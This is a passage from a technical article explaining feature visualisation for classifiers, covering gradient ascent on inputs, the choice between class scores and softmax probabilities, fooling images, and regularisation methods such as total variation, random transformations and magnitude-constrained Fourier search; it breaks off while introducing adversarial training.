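# Synthesising inputs that maximise a classifier's class probability, and their limits as explanations of nonlinear features

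## What it means to ask a classifier for its preferred input

Feature visualisation is a method for explaining a trained machine-learning model. The investigator keeps the model's parameters fixed and constructs an input that makes the model, or some part of it, respond as strongly as possible. For a classifier, the usual target is a class, such as "ladybird", and the investigator searches for the image that maximises the model's response for that class. The result is a synthesised input, generated by an optimisation procedure rather than recorded by a camera or microphone. The investigator then examines it, hoping that the pattern it contains is the one the model relies on.

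The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus, meaning only that the cell responds most strongly to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the machine-learning method as the counterpart of this in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

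### Classifiers, scores and feature extractors

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, represented as a list of numbers, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers first compute one number per class, called the class score or logit. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each class score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

In a Stanford lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) compute class scores for a four-pixel picture with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, so the classifier labels the picture a dog.

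To turn scores into probabilities, classifiers commonly use the softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the score of class k and pₖ is its class probability. Another example from the same lecture has scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the class probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them.

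In many classifiers, a feature extractor first maps the original signal to a list of numbers, called coefficients, and the classifier's weights multiply those instead of the raw data. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, took UNI, a large network already trained on microscope images of tissue, left it unchanged, and trained a single linear layer on its output to distinguish nine kinds of colorectal tissue. The extractor can also be a fixed transform instead of a trained network. Saito and Weber (2025), in *Explainable and Class-Revealing Signal Feature Extraction*, used the scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters and absolute values, to turn each signal of 128 time samples into 1,078 coefficients. In both cases the weights apply to the coefficients, while a person can look at the data in the signal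 domain, the space of pixels or time samples in which it was recorded.

### Gradient ascent on the input

Write r(x) for the response under study. It may be a class score, a class probability, or the activation (the output value) of a single unit inside a neural network. The task is to find

x* = arg max r(x), over all inputs x that satisfy some limit.

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) posed the problem in this form, with x limited to a fixed length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and named it "activation maximization".

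The standard solution uses the gradient of the response r with respect to the input x. This is a list with one entry for each number in x, giving how fast r rises when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For the four-pixel cat score, the gradient is the weights, (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0). For a deep network it takes more work, but existing training software can compute it using backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through each layer. Training uses this procedure to adjust the parameters to suit the data. Feature visualisation keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead. Plain gradient ascent then works as follows.

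1. Keep every parameter of the model at the value that training left it with.
2. Choose a starting input x₀. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient ∇r(xₜ) at the current input.
4. Take a small step uphill: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε∇r(xₜ). The step size ε is a matter of trial and error.
5. Rescale the new input to the permitted length. Erhan and colleagues used the average length of the examples in their dataset.
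6. Return to step 3, and stop when the response no longer rises by much or after a set number of steps.

The number of steps varies a good deal. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 for each image in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), and Gustav and colleagues ran 8,192.

Gradient ascent may not find the input that produces the highest response, because a deep network's response has many local maxima and the starting point determines which one the search reaches. Erhan and colleagues expected this to cause problems and were surprised that it caused so few. They studied units in two kinds of network trained without labels, on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural-image patches of 12 by 12. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer agreed,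 and they suspected that the simplicity of their data had contributed to the earlier agreement.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the classes of a large image classifier, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the labels give each class its own output, nobody has to work out afterwards what each unit represents. They started from an image of zeros and, instead of fixing the image's length, subtracted λ times its squared length from the class score as a penalty. The core of the procedure has changed little since. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same update, but encode the image differently, on networks of between 4 million and 86 million parameters.

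### Attribution and dataset examples

People often confuse feature visualisation with attribution, and the two have at times shared a name. Attribution starts from an existing input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature of the input. Feature visualisation describes the classifier itself, by finding the input that would score highest, so the two can give different answers that are both correct. In the four-pixel picture, the pixels contributed 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0 to the cat score, so the second pixel, which was bright and had a negative weight, accounts for nearly all of the poor result. But the fourth pixel dominates the picture of a given length that would earn the highest cat score, because its weight of 2.0 is by far the largest, although that pixel was almost black in the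 actual picture and hardly affected the score.

Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradient for attribution and for synthesising a class image, in the same paper. For attribution, they computed the gradient once, at a real photograph, and ranked the pixels by the size of their gradient entries, which produced a saliency map specific to that photograph. To make the class image, they followed the gradient over many steps, without using a photograph at any stage.

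A more serious alternative is to skip the optimisation, run the model over a large collection of real inputs and look at the ones with the strongest responses. This method is easy to understand and its results are always realistic. But Erhan and colleagues thought it needlessly restrictive, since the collection may not contain the most informative inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues add that a real image contains too many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The top nine images, a common choice, may also show only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit.

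*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes a case where optimisation seems to have helped. The paper studies features of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which are recurring patterns of activity picked out by a second, separately trained network. For feature 9984, the strongest dataset images had no object or texture in common. The synthesised images showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, which makes it easier to see that the dataset images share a diagonal composition. This is a judgement by eye on a hand-picked feature, so it is limited evidence for the method in general. The synthesised images also drove the feature beyond its normal range, to between 7 and 10.6, compared with an observed maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

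Dataset examples have the clear advantage of variety, including inputs that excite a unit only moderately, whereas optimisation tends to return one extreme input. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) concede this in *Feature Visualization*, but argue for optimisation because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. That seems right, within limits. A synthesised input contains something sufficient for a strong response, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it, but this doesn't show whether ordinary inputs produce their responses in the same way.

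### The linear case

There is one setting in which the preferred input can be worked out on paper, and much of the method's appeal comes from it. Take an input of two numbers and a class score with weights (3, 4):

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

With no limit on x, the problem has no solution, because doubling an input doubles its score. We therefore limit the length of x to at most 1. The input (1, 0) then scores 3, and (0, 1) scores 4. An even split, (0.71, 0.71), scores about 4.95, and the best input, (0.6, 0.8), scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

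A weighted sum equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, and the input's length and the cosine are each at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 5. It reaches 5 only when the input has length 1 and points in the same direction as the weights. For inputs with any number of values, the synthesised input is therefore the weight vector, rescaled. Adding a constant to the score does not change which input maximises it.

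Gradient ascent quickly approaches (0.6, 0.8). Starting from (1, 0), with a step size of 0.1 and the input rescaled to length 1 after every step, it raises the score from 3 to 4.04, 4.56, 4.80 and 4.91 in four steps. The squared-length penalty of Simonyan and colleagues leads to the same direction, because the best input is then the weight vector divided by 2λ, which is (0.6, 0.8) when λ = 2.5.

The method looks like an explanation because, for a linear score, the synthesised input shows the weights as a picture or waveform that a person can inspect, and those weights determine the score up to a constant. Erhan and colleagues started from this fact. Researchers had long displayed the weights of a network's first layer as small images, and activation maximisation produces the same image for a first-layer unit. Deeper units have no weights directly on the pixels, so the synthesised input is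 used instead.

The identity fails once a nonlinear step comes between the signal and the weights. Suppose a feature extractor turns the two numbers into two coefficients, |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, and the classifier gives them weights of 3 and 4. The rescaled weight vector (0.6, 0.8), used as a signal, produces coefficients of 1.4 and 0.2 and a score of 5. The signal (0.99, −0.14), also of length 1, scores 7.07, as do (−0.14, 0.99) and the versions of both with their signs reversed. These four signals are the best inputs, but none of them resembles the weights, and their average is a signal of zeros with a score of 0.

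Deep networks behave like this on a larger scale. Erhan and colleagues wrote out the gradient for a second-layer unit in a network whose first layer passes each sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. The gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer weight patterns, where each pattern is multiplied by its connection to the unit and by the slope of its sigmoid at the current input. If no first-layer unit is on a flat part of its curve, the gradient points roughly in the same direction as the sum weighted by the connections alone, which earlier researchers had drawn as a shortcut. Units on a flat part contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and which units these are depends on the input. When Erhan and colleagues compared the pictures, the shortcut seemed to recover only parts of what activation maximisation found.

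Saito and Weber faced the same difficulty with the scattering transform. Their classifier used few of the 1,078 coefficients, and these were easy to list, but it was hard to tell what they meant as a stretch of signal. They therefore searched among the signals themselves, passing each candidate through the extractor and the classifier together.

### The choices involved

The result of synthesising a classifier's preferred input depends on several choices. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort existing methods by the quantity they study, the constraint they impose and how they produce images.

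The objective is the quantity being maximised, which for a class can be the score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score, while Saito and Weber maximised the probability. The constraint determines which inputs are eligible. Limiting the input vector's length is enough in the linear case, but for a deep network it tends to allow images that look like noise, so most work since 2009 has added stronger constraints. Gradient ascent is the default search method wherever the gradient is informative. Otherwise, derivative-free methods, which only compare values of the objective, are available.

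Someone then has to look at the result and describe it in words, which is harder than it sounds. Gustav and colleagues asked four pathologists to name the tissue in real and synthesised images, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.75 for the real images and 0.31 for the synthesised ones.

This interpretation also needs a test other than a strong response. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts human brain activity, targeting a region known to respond to faces. The resulting images had face-like features, as one would hope, but they also drove the predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

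## Choosing what to maximise: the class probability, its logarithm or the class score

For a single linear score, the preferred input is a rescaled copy of the weight vector. A real classifier computes at least two scores, so the investigator must choose between raising the target class's score and raising its probability, which also depends on every rival score. Three common ways to raise the probability are to maximise pₖ, maximise log pₖ or minimise 1/pₖ. All three rank inputs in the same order, so without a penalty they have the same best input. They differ in how fast a gradient search moves and in how they trade off against a penalty.

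### Gradients of the four objectives

The logarithm is the easiest place to start, because it separates the class score from everything else:

log pₖ = sₖ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The gradient of the last term is Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)∇sⱼ divided by Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Since exp(sⱼ) divided by that sum is pⱼ, we get

∇ log pₖ = ∇sₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇sⱼ

The gradient of the log-probability log pₖ, written D here, is the gradient of the class's own score minus the probability-weighted mean of all the score gradients. By the chain rule, the gradients of the probability and its reciprocal are ∇pₖ = pₖD and ∇(1/pₖ) = −D/pₖ.

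| Objective | Direction of the step | Factor in front of D at pₖ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise pₖ | pₖD | 0.001 |
| Maximise log pₖ | D | 1 |
| Minimise 1/pₖ | D/pₖ | 1,000 |
| Maximise sₖ | ∇sₖ | does not apply |

The three probability objectives therefore give steps in the same direction that differ only in length. When a 1,000-class network gives every class the same score, each has a probability of 0.001, and a search that starts from noise may well begin near that value. At that probability, with a step size that suits log pₖ, a search on pₖ would move a thousandth as far, and a search on 1/pₖ a thousand times as far.

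At the other end, all three flatten. The class's own gradient appears twice in D, and collecting the terms gives

D = (1 − pₖ)(∇sₖ − mean gradient of the rivals)

where the mean weights each rival by its share of the remaining probability. As pₖ approaches 1, the factor 1 − pₖ shrinks to nothing. At pₖ = 0.99, the number in front of the second bracket is 0.0099 for pₖ, 0.0100 for log pₖ and 0.0101 for 1/pₖ. The gradient of the raw score has no such factor, so a search on the score carries on.

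Computer arithmetic makes the flattening worse. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) measure confidence by the margin m, which is the class score minus the logarithm of the rivals' summed exponentials, so that pₖ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Standard code adds e⁻ᵐ to 1, and the sum rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format bf16 this happens at about 5.5, where pₖ is only 0.996. The computed gradient of log pₖ with respect to the class's own score then becomes exactly zero, while the gradients for the rival scores remain nonzero, so the update only pushes rivals down. These remaining gradients are tiny, but optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient by its recent size and can turn them into a sizeable step. Barron and colleagues studied this in training, but the arithmetic is the same when optimising the input.

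### Raising the probability without new evidence

Suppose the target class has a score of 2 and two other classes have scores of 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising the target's score by 2 gives (4, 1, 0) and increases its probability to 0.936. Lowering the other two scores by 2 instead gives (2, −1, −2) and the same probability, because the gaps between the scores are the same. Scores of (1, −2, −3) also give 0.936, even though the target's score has fallen. Of these three changes, only the first means that the input contains more evidence for the target class.

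Simonyan and colleagues made their class images by maximising the class score, because a search can raise the class probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability, and reported that the results were "not visually prominent".

An example with two input numbers shows the effect on the picture. Give the target class the weights (3, 4) from the linear example and its only rival the weights (3, 0). Among inputs of length 1, the target's score is highest at (0.6, 0.8). But the gap between the scores is 4x₂, so the target's probability is highest at (0, 1). The first input number is 0 there, even though it contributes to the target's score, because it raises both scores equally. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) proves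 the general version for two linear classes. The input that maximises log pₖ minus a penalty on the squared distance from a starting point is found by moving from that point in the direction of the target's weight vector minus the rival's.

Whether omitting shared features is a fault depends on the question. Nguyen and colleagues see it as an advantage. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to strongly activate "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and another class's score can even end up higher than the target's. Such an image may not show what is particular to a hartebeest, so they recommend maximising the softmax or its logarithm. The same difference appears in attribution, which estimates which pixels matter in a given photograph. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found that maps computed from the scores look very similar for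 similar classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of elephant, while maps computed from the probabilities look rather different.

I would therefore not settle the matter by asking which objective yields the higher probability.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that a method built on the class probability will obviously do better than one built on the class score when both are measured by class probability.

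### Why images made from probabilities looked worse

*Feature Visualization* reports, like Simonyan and colleagues, that optimising class scores gave better-looking images than optimising class probabilities. It gives the usual explanation, that maximising a probability pushes down the evidence for other classes, but also hypothesises that optimising through the softmax is harder.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) offers a mechanism for the poor images. The gradient of pₖ contains pₖ as a factor, so it vanishes when pₖ is small. The images may therefore be poor because the search is badly conditioned, and not because of the other classes.

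A penalty can stop the search during this slow start. Suppose the input is a single number x, the class score exceeds its only rival's by x − 8, and the penalty is 0.005x². At x = 0 the probability is 0.0003. A gradient search that starts there and maximises pₖ minus the penalty stops at x = 0.03, because beyond that point the penalty rises faster than the probability. A far better input lies at x = 10.1, where the probability is 0.89. Maximising log pₖ minus the penalty, or minimising 1/pₖ plus the penalty, avoids this early stop and leads to the best inputs for those objectives, x = 10.2 and x = 10.3 respectively.

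When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada considered pₖ itself, they noticed a useless optimum very near the starting point. They show that, for linear scores, log pₖ with a squared-distance penalty has exactly one optimum. The same is true of 1/pₖ, which is convex because it is then a sum of exponentials of linear functions. Neither guarantee holds with a nonlinear feature extractor.

Maximising the logarithm could separate the two explanations, since it removes the factor pₖ from the gradient but keeps the influence of the rival classes. The results conflict. *Feature Visualization* tried an equivalent reformulation and found it no better than the raw probability, which is evidence against the slow start being the main cause. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* found that log pₖ worked well, but used it with a learned prior, which improves images by itself. Both findings rest on impressions of image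 quality, so the question remains open.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct a classifier's private training data, so its results can be judged by a firmer standard, which is whether they resemble real training examples. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that an input can have a high log-probability because it is easy to tell apart from other classes, even if it is not close to the training data, and proposes maximising the class score instead. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) points to the flattening near pₖ = 1. In its experiments, the gradient of the log-probability objective quickly fell to zero, while an objective based on the margin between scores kept raising the target score.

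### What a class score leaves undetermined

Maximising the class score also has a weakness. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes that adding any function of the input, g(x), to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged. If g(x) is ten times the brightness of the top left pixel, maximising any class score will produce an image with a bright top left pixel, even though g(x) has no effect on the predictions.

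Ordinary training compares probabilities with labels, so it does little to determine this common part. Simonyan and colleagues obtained understandable class images, which suggests that the common part need not dominate, though it still could.

A class score would be the ideal objective if the common part, g(x), equalled log p(x), the log-density of natural inputs. Since sₖ = log pₖ + g(x), the score would then measure how common each combination of input and class is, and maximising it would give the most typical member of the class. A classifier has no particular reason to learn this g(x), but the investigator can supply log p(x) separately and add it to log pₖ.

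If two equally common classes of a single number x are normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of the class with mean 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). This probability is 0.88 at x = 1 and keeps rising with x, so maximising it favours x = 10 over x = 1, even though x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the class mean. Adding log p(x), where p(x) is the density of x over both classes, to the logarithm of the class probability moves the optimum to x = 1.

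In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) derive the corresponding result for mixtures of normal distributions. The gradient of log pₖ combines differences between class centres, while the gradient of the joint density points at the centre of the target class. They found that weighting the two gradients properly improved the output of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) starts from the same decomposition.

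In this sense, *Feature Visualization* calls probability a principled objective under a strong prior. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reaches the same conclusion for log pₖ, and treats the squared-length penalty as a crude prior that assumes normally distributed pixels.

### Optima at infinity and the use of 1/pₖ

Without a prior or a penalty, there is often no best input. Softmax probabilities never reach 1 for finite scores, so if enlarging the input widens the gaps between the chosen class's score and the others, a larger input always gives a higher probability. The scattering transform behaves this way. Doubling a signal doubles every coefficient, since the filters and averages are linear and the absolute values scale with their input.

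In the earlier example, with gaps of 1 and 2, increasing the signal's amplitude without changing its shape raises the class probability if we ignore the constants in the scores. The probability is 0.665 for the original signal, 0.867 at twice the amplitude, 0.950 at three times and 0.99995 at ten times.

Scores grow without limit in the same way, so *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) subtracts a squared-length penalty from the class score. It uses the score reached, rather than the probability, as a sign of how well a participant's model has learned a class, because the probability could be close to 1 for every class.

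Saito and Weber minimise 1/pₖ plus penalties on the signal's absolute values and roughness. Their search uses no derivatives, so the steepness of 1/pₖ does not affect it directly. Instead, 1/pₖ affects the result by setting how much added penalty each gain in probability can offset.

| Rise in pₖ | Gain in pₖ | Gain in log pₖ | Fall in 1/pₖ | Rise in class score, rivals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
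| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.303 | 900 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.609 | 8 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.588 | 0.889 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

While the class is improbable, 1/pₖ outweighs almost any reasonable penalty, so in effect the search first raises pₖ and then keeps the signal simple. Raising pₖ from 0.5 to 0.9 still lowers 1/pₖ by 0.889, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.101, so making that last step with a change that adds more than 0.101 to the penalties makes the total worse.

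The raw score would not work with these penalties. Doubling the signal doubles both penalties and the score, apart from the score's constant, so the best amplitude would be either zero or infinite. A squared-length penalty quadruples instead, so the best amplitude is finite. *On Interpreting Sonar Waveforms via the Scattering Transform* (Weber, 2021) had combined the raw score with this penalty, maximising the weighted sum of the coefficients minus the squared length of the signal.

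### A blank signal classified as a bell

In the dissertation, Weber also warns about reading class probabilities as evidence. A logistic regression, which is a softmax over linear scores, was trained on raw signals from three artificial classes named bell, funnel and cylinder after their shapes. It was right about 94% of the time. Given a signal of all zeros, it assigned 94% probability to bell, 6% to funnel and 0.0004% to cylinder.

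The weights contribute nothing when the signal is blank, so these figures come entirely from the constants. The bell's constant exceeds the funnel's by about 2.8 and the cylinder's by about 12.4, so the classifier answers "bell" unless the signal provides evidence against it. Weber concludes that the bell's weights characterise a bell by the absence of activity near the front, around sample 35. The cylinder's weights generally respond to features a cylinder does have, with some activity throughout the middle.

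If the search minimises 1/pₖ plus the penalties, 1/pₖ starts at 1.064 for the bell and cannot go below 1, so no signal with penalties above 0.064 can beat the blank one. For the cylinder, 1/pₖ starts at about 250,000, so a substantial pattern can beat the blank signal even if its penalties are large.

The input that maximises the raw score would have a trough near the front, where real bells merely have little activity, so switching to the score would not make the bell's weights a positive description of bells. Calculating the class probabilities of a blank input takes almost no compute and shows how much of a high probability was there before the search began.

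## Constraining the search so that the result is readable

Unconstrained gradient ascent on a deep network's input pixels rarely produces a recognisable picture, whichever objective it follows. It usually ends in an image full of fine-grained noise, which the network still assigns to the chosen class with near certainty. The constraint chosen often affects the picture more than the objective does.

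### Images that fool a classifier

In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had hoped to produce recognisable images using two trained networks. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, and its first guess is wrong 42.6% of the time. LeNet reads handwritten digits and gets 0.94% wrong.

Their main search method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. For each class, it stores the image that has received the highest probability so far. In each round, it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for every class where it gets a higher probability.

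The search used two image encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel's value starts at random and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation changes many pixels and the images tend to have symmetry and repetition. The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures, as people had already shown by breeding images and repeatedly selecting the ones they liked.

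For digits, the direct encoding produced images that looked like static, with class probabilities of 99.99%, in fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, its median class probability was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs. Gradient ascent, starting from the average training image plus a little noise, also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

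The indirectly encoded image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and many others repeated some feature of their class over and over. Removing some of the repeats often lowered the class probability a little. An image that fools a classifier can therefore still contain features the classifier uses.

One possible repair is to retrain the network with the fooling images as an extra class. This failed for digits, even after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, one round cut the median class probability of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable, human-bred pictures as fooling images, so it had at least partly learned to detect the encoding used to generate them.

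Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is that a classifier learns to separate classes. This divides the whole space of possible images into regions, and the region for "lion" may be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of lions. A search for the highest probability can end anywhere in the region, including outside that part. A model of p(x), the density of natural images, could identify an image found there as improbable, but a classifier contains no such model.

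### Why the noise is so fine

Adversarial examples are real images altered, often too slightly to see, so that a network gives them the wrong label. An attacker can find one with the same gradient ascent, starting from a photograph instead of noise. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions an image of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a slight alteration.

Small changes to each pixel are enough to raise the class probability sharply because there are so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the entries of the class score's gradient average 0.01 in absolute value. Changing every number by 0.01, with the same sign as its gradient entry, then raises the score by about 15 if the gradient stays roughly constant. If the rival scores stay fixed, this raises a class probability of 0.001 to 0.9997.

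This does not explain why the pattern varies so much from pixel to pixel. *Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of that variation to strided convolution and pooling, which are common in image networks, but says that nobody fully understands the effect.

A convolution slides a small filter across the image, and a stride of 2 moves it two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are each in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 are in only one. With equal filter weights and equally important outputs, the gradients at pixels 2 to 5 are 1, 2, 1, 2. This alternating pattern comes from the stride and doesn't reflect anything in the class. Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven because it keeps only the largest value in each window and passes the whole gradient to that position.

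### Penalties on size and roughness

The mildest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) from the response, so that the search maximises r(x) − R(x). Simonyan and colleagues, for example, penalise the image's squared length. In gradient ascent, this penalty shrinks the whole image by a fixed fraction at every step, which stops pixel values from becoming extreme. But it does little to reduce noise, because noise and a smooth picture of the same length receive the same penalty.

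Total variation targets the noise directly, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, combine it with a size penalty. In its basic form it is

R(x) = Σ (h² + v²)^(β/2)

where h and v are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, and the sum runs over all pixels. The exponent β determines how edges fare, as a single row of four pixels shows.

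| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 1 | ⅓ |

Setting β = 1 penalises a sharp edge no more than a gradual ramp, whereas β = 2 penalises it three times as much, so the search softens edges. However, β = 1 also allows isolated spikes, which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw when they used it to reconstruct photographs from a network's activations. Saito and Weber's penalties on absolute values and roughness serve the same purpose for time signals.

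Another option is to blur the image slightly before each step:

xₜ₊₁ = blur(xₜ) + ε∇r(xₜ)

Any image is a sum of waves, from low frequencies (broad variations of light and dark) to high frequencies (fine texture), and blurring weakens the high frequencies most. Suppose each blur preserves 99% of a coarse wave and 50% of a fine one, and the gradient adds one unit to both at every step. The coarse wave grows towards 100 units, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the fine wave towards only 2. *Feature Visualization* notes that blurring amounts to penalising the square of each wave's amplitude, with a weight that depends on its frequency.

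Smoothing also blurs the edges and fine texture of real objects. A classifier may recognise a fabric by its weave, but a strongly smoothed image won't show the weave. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges better but still removes faint texture.

### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Instead of penalising fine detail, the search can demand an image that still works after small movements. The objective becomes the average response over random transformations τ:

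x* = arg max E[r(τ(x))]

Each step applies one random transformation to the image, computes the gradient through it and updates the untransformed image. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps. At each step, it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

Averaging the score over shifted copies of an image suppresses noise. Suppose the image is a stripe pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, and the score is the sum of its pixels weighted by the same pattern. Shifting the image by one pixel reverses the score's sign, so the average over the two positions is zero. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels, scored the same way, keeps 98% of its score after a one-pixel shift. A 16-pixel shift would reverse that score too if it came from a fixed template, but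 image classifiers respond in much the same way to an object in different places, so real features tend to survive.

For AlexNet's "tree frog" class, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that random shifts gave larger and crisper structures. The method hides any sensitivity to exact position, size or tilt. If a classifier used a mark in one corner pixel because of a flaw in the data, a search with random shifts would probably miss it.

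### Searching by frequency

A further approach describes the image by its waves instead of its pixels. The Fourier transform F converts an image into a list of complex numbers, one per wave, each with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). *Feature Visualization* writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

and searches over z. The fixed weights w are larger for low frequencies, which contain most of the energy in natural images, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The method also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

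The weighting rules out no image and leaves the best inputs unchanged, but it changes the path the search takes. In plain gradient ascent on z, the weight enters twice, once in the gradient and once when z becomes an image. If w is 1 for a coarse wave and 0.1 for a fine one, equal gradients build up the coarse wave 100 times as fast. Since nobody runs the search to the end, the fine waves stay weak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local maxima.

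The approach fails on large recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) synthesised ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. The researchers had not seen this in older networks.

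Their solution, MACO, fixes every wave's magnitude and searches only over the phases φ:

φ* = arg max E[r(τ(F⁻¹(m e^{iφ})))]

Here m is the list of average magnitudes over a set of natural images. The method leaves the phase free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's length, as in the original procedure of Erhan and colleagues, and there is no penalty weight to tune. The only random transformations left are a crop and added noise.

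Fel and colleagues tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. Their 174 participants saw synthesised images for a class, then two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden, and had to choose the copy that produced the stronger response. People who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the older Fourier method. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing none.

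But the constraint lowers the class score. When Fel and colleagues removed the crop and the noise from MACO, the score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, while the images became less like photographs. Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features, rose from 208 to 325. Fixed magnitudes also give every class the same amount of fine detail, whether it is a zebra or a clear sky. The researchers acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, especially if the classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

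### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Changing the classifier can remove the noise without any constraint on the image. Adversarial training chooses the parameters θ to minimise the average over the training data of

max L(θ; x + δ, y), over all changes δ of length at most ε

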